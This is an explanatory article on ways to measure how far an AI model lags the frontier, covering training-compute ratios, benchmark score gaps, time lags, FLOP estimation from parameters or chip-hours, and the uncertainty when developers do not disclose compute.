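# Measuring how far a given AI model sits behind the frontier of its time

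## What does it mean for a model to be behind the frontier?

In artificial intelligence, the frontier is the set of most capable models, or of largest training runs, known at a given date. Most models are behind it, and people describe the distance in several ways that cannot be converted into one another. Suppose a group of universities trains a language model on a national supercomputer. One observer reports that the model had a tenth of the compute of the frontier, another that it ranked fortieth, and another that it was a year behind, and all three are right. The first compares the computation used to train the model with that used in the largest known training run. The second means that thirty-nine models ranked above it in a particular list on a particular day. The third compares the model's release date with the date when an earlier model first reached the same score.

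### Parameters, tokens, compute and scores

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. During training, a program runs text through the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions of the text. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models of moderate size, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, each trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

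Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of training tokens and the number of parameters active for each token, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. The larger LLM-jp-4 model, for example, has 32 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. Its training should therefore have needed less compute than that of the 8-billion-parameter model.

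Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training a leading system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

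Compute is an input to training. Researchers measure the resulting capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, so Epoch AI also combines dozens of them into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Arenas use human votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and a statistical fit turns the votes into a rating for each model.

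### Three yardsticks on one model

These quantities give three ways to state a model's distance from the frontier. The compute ratio is the model's training compute divided by that of the largest known run at the time of the model's release. Scores at release can be compared as a gap, which is the frontier's score minus the model's on that date, or as a rank. The time lag is the number of months between the release of the first model to reach a given score and the release of the later model that matched it.

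One example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025. The figures below are derived from the table of models that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models. The table lists DeepSeek-V3.2 with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an ECI score of 146.5.

| Yardstick | Point of comparison | Distance of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | xAI's Grok 4, about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 1/120 |
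| Score gap | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 points | 7 points |
| Time lag | OpenAI's o3, 147.3 points, released in April 2025 | at least 7½ months |

The lag is "at least" 7½ months because some model older than o3 may have reached 146.5 first. The first row alone suggests a hopelessly outclassed model, while the last row suggests one within a year of the best. The arithmetic is correct in both, but the rows differ in their units and in which of three models they compare it with.

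### What a claim has to state

Much of the confusion comes from not saying whether "frontier" refers to the most capable model or the largest training run, which can belong to different companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines frontier AI by ability, as particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eighth of its estimate for Grok 4, released a month earlier. GPT-5 nevertheless scored 150.0 against Grok 4's 147.4, so it led in ability at release despite using far less compute. Epoch AI marks both compute estimates as speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the example supports the principle better than the exact ratio. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) that laboratories with little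 compute can use it more efficiently, and that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. The choice of reference run also changes the result greatly, since DeepSeek-V3.2 used 1/120 of Grok 4's compute but about 1/16 of GPT-5's.

A claim that a model is behind the frontier must also specify which models it is being compared with. Nobody outside the companies can observe all models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that public knowledge is especially thin about systems that companies use only internally. In practice, the frontier therefore means the best models that developers have released, or at least announced. The gap between announcement and release can be large. Epoch AI's table has two dates for o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first presented it, and 16 April 2025, when the version with the listed score came out. Counting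 from the earlier date would increase DeepSeek-V3.2's lag from 7½ months to more than eleven.

A model's rank depends most on which other models are on the list. One list from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the best-known arena for chat models, had 261 models on 23 December 2025. Another LMArena list, dated 30 December and based on a different pool of votes, had 292. Google and Anthropic held the first nine places on the later list, so a model in tenth place could have come from the third-best developer. Ranks can also be very uncertain. The model in sixth place on the earlier list had only 204 votes, and LMArena gave its plausible rank as anywhere from 1 to 55. A rank such as fortieth therefore means very little without the list it came from and its margin of error.

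A model's gap in points also depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6, about 6 points below the best model in Epoch AI's table at that time. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points, although Kimi K2.6 had not changed. Its time lag stayed the same, because a new top model does not alter the date on which an earlier model first reached 151.6. This is one reason to measure every model at its own release, since a gap taken from today's leaderboard combines the model's initial gap with the frontier's progress since then.

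Finally, a statement of how far a model is behind should specify the tasks. The LLM-jp-4 team reports performance comparable to strong open-weight models on Japanese benchmarks, which are the relevant test for a model meant for Japan but don't measure other skills, such as programming. Even for the same class of models, the lag varies by subject. The list of studies in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of four months on the general index but six to seven on cybersecurity. The statement should also specify the harness (the prompts, tools, budget and software of the test), because the same model can score differently under another one.

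One usable claim about DeepSeek-V3.2 is therefore that, on 1 December 2025, it scored 7 points below the best released model on the ECI. This is clumsier than "seven months behind", but a reader can check it.

### Open against closed, public against private

Nearly all published estimates of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. A closed model is available only through its developer's service or licensed hosts. Although many people call open-weight models "open source", most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly describes a spectrum, from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and paid API access, to releases of weights,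 data and code.

Whether a model's weights are open is separate from who paid for its training and whose machines it ran on. Most open-weight models near the frontier come from companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, and OpenAI, with its gpt-oss models, in the United States. These companies paid for the training themselves and then released the weights. A public-supercomputer model is one trained mainly on a publicly funded research machine. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lists several, among them BLOOM, a language model trained on the French machine Jean Zay, and the image-and-text models that the non-profit LAION trained on machines in Germany and Italy. Apertus, trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, is a later example. Its engineers' paper, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), calls it a first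 for academia at 70 billion parameters.

These university models are open-weight too, but the published lag for open-weight models does not apply to them. The four-month figure in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) is for "the most capable open-weight models". Such figures are based on the first models to reach each score. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between the first closed model crossing a given score and the first open-weight model crossing it. An open-weight model that reaches the same score a year later does not affect the result, and the open-weight models that got there first have had company budgets.

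*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), an economics paper, measured each model's distance from the top arena score on its release date and found that open models tend to sit further from the frontier than closed ones. Those open models came mostly from companies, and the paper gives no separate figure for public ones, so the distance for a model trained on a public supercomputer has to be measured directly.

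Some projects are hard to class as public or private. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) discusses Thomson, a model family that its developers brought into the debate on "sovereign" AI (models under a country's or an institution's own control). They built it by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. A high score for such a model reflects Alibaba's compute as well as the later developers' work, so a compute ratio that counted only the later training would greatly overstate its developers' efficiency. *Project Greenhouse* does not class Thomson as fully open and sovereign, because details of the underlying models remain unpublished. When measuring distance, it is sensible to count the base model's compute too, and to treat a model as public only if most of its training ran on public machines.

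### Why the distance matters

One use of measuring the gap is to judge what publicly funded compute achieves. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a "usable" language model for 8 to 14 million dollars on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 19 to 32 million on the older A100s, while frontier systems cost hundreds of millions to billions. It argues that a middle-income country does not need to match the frontier, only to have a model sufficient for its institutions. That may well be right, but a cost estimate cannot establish it. A government also needs to know how good a model at that price would be, and how it would compare with the open-weight models that companies already offer for download. If the public model is clearly weaker than those, the case for it has to rest on other benefits, such as control over the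 data or the complete record of training that the LLM-jp-4 team publishes. Those can be good reasons, but none of the three yardsticks measures them.

The other use is in deciding whether to release a model's weights. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that anyone can run and adapt an open-weight model privately, which rules out many of the measures closed developers use to detect and disrupt misuse. The developer also can't recall the weights after release. Risk assessors therefore consider marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues propose basing the level of scrutiny on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, one at parity would get standardised evaluation,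 and one well below would get lighter measures.

The risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on how it compares with the best existing open-weight model as well as with the closed frontier. A company that hosts a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off, so the first downloadable model to match a dangerous capability adds risk even if it scores no higher. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this, since they would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and would judge it by what a skilled team could extract through further training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before its release in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But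 DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models performed comparably on the test, so on this measure the release added little that people could not already download.

This reasoning is limited, however the gap is measured, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable when assessed alone, can add up to a substantial one.

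## How large was the training run beside the largest known one?

To calculate the compute ratio, you need the model's training compute and that of the largest run known on its release date. Many developers don't publish a FLOP total, but outsiders can often estimate one. In 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described two ways to do this: counting the arithmetic operations the training required, or working out how many the chips performed in the time they ran.

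### Counting the arithmetic

When a token passes through a network, each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the product goes into a running sum. A forward pass, which produces a prediction, therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change every parameter so that the prediction improves, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

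> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The token count includes repeats, so text used twice in training counts twice. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the result about thirty times too high.

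The formula slightly undercounts compute even for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It omits part of the computation in the attention layers, which relate each token to the others in the same passage, and that part grows with the length of the passage. An NVIDIA benchmarking guide lists 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶, about 8% less.

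### Counting the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

> training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the training run achieved. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database, works through the calculation for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The model's developers reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying that by 86,400 seconds in a day, the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

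Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large runs, and Sevilla and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for language models when no better estimate is available. The peak itself depends on the number format. According to NVIDIA, an H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format can double the estimate. Epoch AI prefers to count the arithmetic operations when it has the details, since the hardware method usually requires assuming a utilisation rate.

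### Checking one against the other

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because the company published nearly everything that both methods need. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens, 3.8 × 10²⁵ total FLOP, and 38–43% utilisation on up to 16,000 H100s. Microsoft's catalogue page for a smaller model in the family, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists the 405B model's training time as 30.84 million GPU hours.

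| Method | Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's published total | – | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Arithmetic | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 41% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips, less 10% lost time | the same × 90% | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

The match between the first two rows proves little, because Meta may well have used the same formula. The hardware estimate is a better check, and it is about 19% higher. Lost time could explain part of the difference. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and reports that useful training made up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPU hours include the lost time, the hardware estimate falls to 4.1 × 10²⁵. Adding the attention computation that the formula omits raises the arithmetic estimate to about the same value.

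The agreement is this close partly by luck, since neither source specifies exactly what the GPU hours cover. An estimate based on the hours without a known utilisation would have to assume 30–50%, which gives a range of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵. That range is still precise enough to compare training runs that differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

### The ratio and its reference run

The largest run in Epoch AI's list for July 2024 is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Llama's compute ratio, r, is 3.8 / 5.0 = 0.76. Gemini's figure is much less certain than Llama's, because Epoch AI had to estimate it from benchmark scores and partial hardware details. In *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), Epoch AI said it believed that no model in its data exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. If that was right, 0.38 is a rough lower bound on Llama's ratio.

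Llama used less compute than the largest known run but, on either of two estimates, more than the best-scoring model. That model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released a month before Llama and scored 130.0 on the ECI against Llama's 129.1. Epoch AI's table of May 2026 gives a speculative estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude, which would put Llama's compute at 1.4 times Claude's. An older estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ would make the ratio about 1.1.

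A ratio above 1 means that Meta used more computation than Anthropic to reach about the same score, given the margins of error, not that Llama is more capable. The largest run is the more sensible reference for measuring resources.

The ratio also depends heavily on the release date, because the largest known training compute rises in jumps. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifteenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute. Less than two months later, xAI presented Grok 3, which Epoch AI identifies as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. If DeepSeek-V3 had come out after Grok 3, its ratio would have been about 1/100, based on the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP given for Grok 3 in the May 2026 table.

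### From a ratio to months

Ratios such as 0.76 and 1/100 are hard to picture, and the growth of frontier compute offers a way to express them as time. Suppose that the compute of the largest runs multiplies by g every year. Then t years ago it was g⁻ᵗ of what it is now. Setting this equal to r and solving for t gives

> t = ln(1/r) / ln(g)

With r = 0.1 and g = 5, t is 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Llama's ratio of 0.76 gives two months.

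The alternative is to look up when someone first did a training run of that size. Suppose a model trained with 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP had come out alongside xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute, so the formula gives a lag of 17 months. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which has the same estimated compute as the hypothetical model, in December 2023, so the lookup gives 19 months, close to the formula's result.

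The two methods disagree for Llama. The first known run at least as large was again Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 7½ months before Llama's release, but the formula gives a lag of only two months. This is because the formula measures how far a model falls short of the record, regardless of how long the record has stood, and Gemini remained the largest known run for 14 months, until Grok 3. The methods agreed in the first example because Grok 4's record was new.

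Epoch AI's 2026 summary of findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If the imaginary model had come out a year later, in July 2026, the formula would still give 17 months, but the look-up would give 31. Developers may since have made larger runs without disclosing them, which would make the true ratio smaller than a tenth.

Looking up dates has weaknesses too. There are few large runs, so the date often comes from a model of quite a different size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022. The next big step in Epoch AI's data is GPT-4 in March 2023, which used more than eight times as much compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which falls between the two, so it is matched to GPT-4's date even though GPT-4's run was five times as large. This gives a lag of about 32½ months, compared with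 36 from the formula.

The answer also depends on which kinds of model count. According to Epoch AI, the first models above 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. The first language model of similar scale was Google's Meena, in 2020, so a language model of that size is three years further behind if game-playing systems count. It seems better to compare a model only with others of its kind. With that restriction, the look-up is the safer default because it doesn't assume steady growth. The formula is most useful when the record is recent and no earlier run has a similar size.

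### How much the growth rate matters

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI had earlier recommended a factor of 4 to 5 a year as a baseline, and it finds a factor of 4.4 a year for AI models in general since 2010.

| Yearly growth (g) | Llama 3.1 405B, r = 0.76 | A tenth of the compute, r = 0.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, r = 1/120 |
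|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.8 months | 15 months | 32 months |
| 5 times | 2.0 months | 17 months | 36 months |
| 4 times | 2.4 months | 20 months | 41 months |
| 2.5 times | 3.6 months | 30 months | 63 months |

The choice of g adds modest error within the range of 4 to 6. Going from 5 to 4 lengthens every lag by 16%, and going from 5 to 6 shortens it by 10%. The last row is a stress test that uses 2.5, the rate at which Epoch AI finds the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is multiplying each year. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if developers devote a larger share of chips to each run or train for longer, but neither can continue indefinitely. If growth in frontier compute slowed to that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the frontier's compute would have a lag of two and a half years.

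An error in the compute estimates, by contrast, shifts the lag by a fixed number of months, however large the gap is. Even Epoch AI's most favourable confidence label allows for an error of a factor of three either way. At g = 5, a factor of three corresponds to ln(3) / ln(5) years, or about 8 months. That changes a three-year lag only moderately, but it is much larger than Llama's two months. For a model so close to the largest run, the evidence supports only the conclusion that the two runs were about the same scale.

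### What the count may leave out

Meta's total and the formula above cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and reason. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Training after pre-training adds varying amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on DeepSeek-V3, took a total of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 6% more than DeepSeek-V3. For the version of R1 released four months later, in May 2025, it estimates 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 21% more than DeepSeek-V3. A count based only on pre-training tokens would leave out this added compute, and the omission would grow as developers used more compute in the later stages.

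Generating the training material also takes compute. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter because it requires only a forward pass, while training on one takes 6. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that during Llama's later training, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and had a second model pick the best. If the answers are of similar length, sampling them takes three to ten times as much compute as training once on the chosen answer.

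Generating synthetic data still took little compute for Llama. Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic (model-written) coding examples, averaging about 850 tokens each. Even if the 405-billion-parameter model had written every token thirty times over, this would have taken about 0.15% of the compute used for its pre-training.

The compute used to write synthetic text can matter far more for a small model. A model of Llama's size would need about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. *UberWeb* calculates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the larger model had written a trillion of those tokens, writing them would have taken more compute than training the small model.

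When a large model acts as a teacher for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute leaves out what was used to train the teacher. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter version took 1.46 million GPU hours to train, according to Microsoft, compared with 30.84 million for the flagship. Adding the teacher's full compute would multiply the smaller model's total by about 22. That seems excessive when one teacher can serve many models, but leaving it out hides where some of the ability came from. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pre-trained base model that forms part of the new one, and records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) separately. Under this rule, a teacher that only supplied text does not seem to count as part of the new model. The practical solution is to report the model's own compute, including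 any base model, and to name the teacher beside it.

Experiments and failed runs are also missing. Meta trained many small models to choose the size of the large one, using at most 10²² FLOP for each, so even a hundred at that limit would have added less than 3%. It also trained a specialised coding model, branched from the main run, on another trillion tokens. If that model had the full 405 billion parameters, this took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6% of the main run's total. GPU hours can include computation repeated after a crash, but the arithmetic count does not, and neither includes runs that the developer abandons.

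These omissions don't affect the ratio if they are the same share of both projects. But a university with a single allocation on a public machine probably makes fewer trial runs than a large company does, so its share may be smaller. In that case, a ratio based on the final runs alone would understate the difference in resources.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when answering, which grows with every token it produces. A model that writes 64,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses over a hundred times as much compute as one that replies in 500 tokens. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and with limits of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 reasoning tokens, all with the same training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute ratio shown next to a benchmark score therefore needs to be accompanied by the reasoning limit used in the test.

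## What can be said when frontier developers do not disclose their compute?

Meta disclosed the parameter count, token count and FLOP total for Llama 3.1 405B, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely do so for their leading models, which are the most likely to belong in the denominator of a compute ratio. Outsiders have to estimate compute from what the companies reveal about their chips, spending and prices, or from how well the models perform. This evidence varies a lot in quality, and an estimate based on performance cannot be used to answer some of the questions people most want to ask about compute.

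### Chips and duration

The hardware method works for a closed model if someone can find out roughly how many chips the developer used and for how long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The chip estimate is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, the low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high figures give 5.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists 3.8 × 10²⁶, which is within that range.

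Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the training run needed more than one cluster and that OpenAI was aiming for "another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's training compute, the target was about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which can serve as a rough check on estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute.

The estimate for Grok 4 has a weaker basis. Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours, worth about $490 million, from what it knew about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At 30–50% utilisation, those hours correspond to 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching the table's figure of 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require 57% utilisation, or some training with faster 8-bit numbers.

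A developer's statement that it multiplied its compute reveals little about the total if the baseline is unknown. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Suppose the rest of the training stayed the same. If reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 used about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it made up 10%, Grok 4 used about 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

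The most notable disclosure of 2026 is also incomplete. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reports that both Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the run used more than 100,000 chips. Neither said how long it lasted, which is needed to calculate compute from the number of chips. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's parameter count either, so compute can't be calculated by counting the training operations.

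The chip count still allows a conditional estimate. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need 146 days to match Grok 4's estimated compute. Astra's Blackwell chips are roughly two and a half times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so the same number would need about 58 days. Astra may therefore be the larger run, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this without knowing how long the training took. Brockman called Astra OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, which fits the upper end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5.

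### Spending, price and speed

If you know what a training run cost, you can divide by the price of a chip-hour to estimate the chip-hours used, and from those the compute. For Mistral Large, a closed model that the French company Mistral released in 2024, Epoch AI began with a press report that training had cost less than €20 million. At an assumed €1.90 per H100-hour, €20 million pays for about 10.5 million hours, which at an assumed 30% utilisation comes to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the reported cost was an upper limit, this estimate is too, provided the assumed price and utilisation are right.

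Companies often describe their costs only loosely. Anthropic told the software developer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI used comments of this kind to derive a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold spread.

A company's total budget is a much worse guide to a model's training compute than the cost of a particular run. Press reports based on documents shown to investors imply that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, although Epoch AI cautions that the documents relied on projections for the last quarter. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 billion would buy 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than nine times the estimate for GPT-4.5. Most of the money went to work other than final training runs, which Epoch AI finds take only a small fraction of research and development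 compute. For the Chinese company MiniMax, Epoch AI's median estimate of that fraction is about 12%, excluding the Hailuo video models.

A model's price and speed are clues to its size. More active parameters mean more arithmetic and more data to move for every token, so a large model tends to be slow and expensive. Lockwood notes that GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, and thinks this probably reflects its size. That is a reasonable reading, but size alone doesn't determine training compute. Ten times the active parameters could mean ten times the compute if the amount of training text stayed the same, or a hundred times if it also grew tenfold.

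Price and speed can help to rank one company's models by size, but they are a poor basis for estimating FLOP. Prices include a profit margin, and speed depends on the model's design and the hardware serving it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its research, summarises measurements from September 2026 of how long models take to begin answering. The delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to it for two Claude 5 models. Comparing delays on long prompts would therefore partly measure that difference in design.

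### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When too little is known about a closed model's training, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

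Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with the actual 3.8 × 10²⁵, and overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6.

Estimating compute from benchmark scores appears to have worked even less well for GPT-4.5. A list that Epoch AI published in mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores, and the later figure of 3.8 × 10²⁶ is about six times as high. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because part of their performance comes from extra computation while answering. Newer models also tend to perform better for each FLOP of compute, so curves fitted to older models overestimate the compute of newer ones.

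Even if compute could be estimated from benchmark scores with perfect calibration, using those estimates to explain ability would be circular. Suppose a score of 60% corresponds to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the fitted curve. A closed model that scores 60% is then entered in the database with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who plots score against compute will find the model exactly on the curve and may take this as evidence that compute determines ability. But the model would appear at the same point even if its developer had really used a third of that compute, or six times as much. Epoch AI therefore says that analyses of the relationship between benchmarks and compute should exclude these estimates, and its database records the method behind each figure so that users can filter them out.

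The same problem affects compute ratios. To the extent that the denominator is estimated from benchmark scores, the ratio restates the score gap and isn't independent evidence. The older estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from benchmark scores, so Llama's ratio of 1.1 to it mostly reflects the two models' similar scores. Llama's ratio of 0.76 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra partly shares this weakness.

### What the labels and blanks mean

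Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label, which it defines as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The May 2026 table labels Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 as likely, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Taken literally, these labels give Grok 4 a range of 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and GPT-5 a range of 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

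With ranges this wide, even the order of the models is uncertain. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 75% chance that Grok 4 used more compute than GPT-5, and about a 54% chance that it used more than GPT-4.5.

These odds are probably too pessimistic, because the labels are broad categories. The bottom of Grok 4's range would put it below GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with 246 million H100-hours. For GPT-4, which has the label "likely", Epoch AI also calculated a specific 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This interval extends a factor of about 2.6 below the estimate and 2.1 above it, much narrower than the label's factor of 10. Where a specific interval exists, it is better to use that than the label.

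The label also describes the least certain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), ignoring any that are blank. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "likely" with no compute figure, so the label cannot refer to their compute. Epoch AI also gives no compute figure for most closed models released after GPT-5. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an exception, with a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

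A blank compute entry means only that Epoch AI has not entered an estimate. But sorting the table by compute to find the largest run skips these rows, which include most of the best-scoring models of late 2025 and 2026.

### GPT-5 and the largest known run

A developer's new flagship model may have used less compute than its last one, so release order is not a reliable guide to undisclosed compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results by using more compute in the later stages of training a smaller model. Until recently, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on the later stages. The reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 made those stages far more productive, and Epoch AI estimates that they allowed a developer to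 cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance.

In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training with the new methods achieves the same result as spending $200 million and $2 million without them. Epoch AI says this tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate based on limited data, and that it varies by benchmark.

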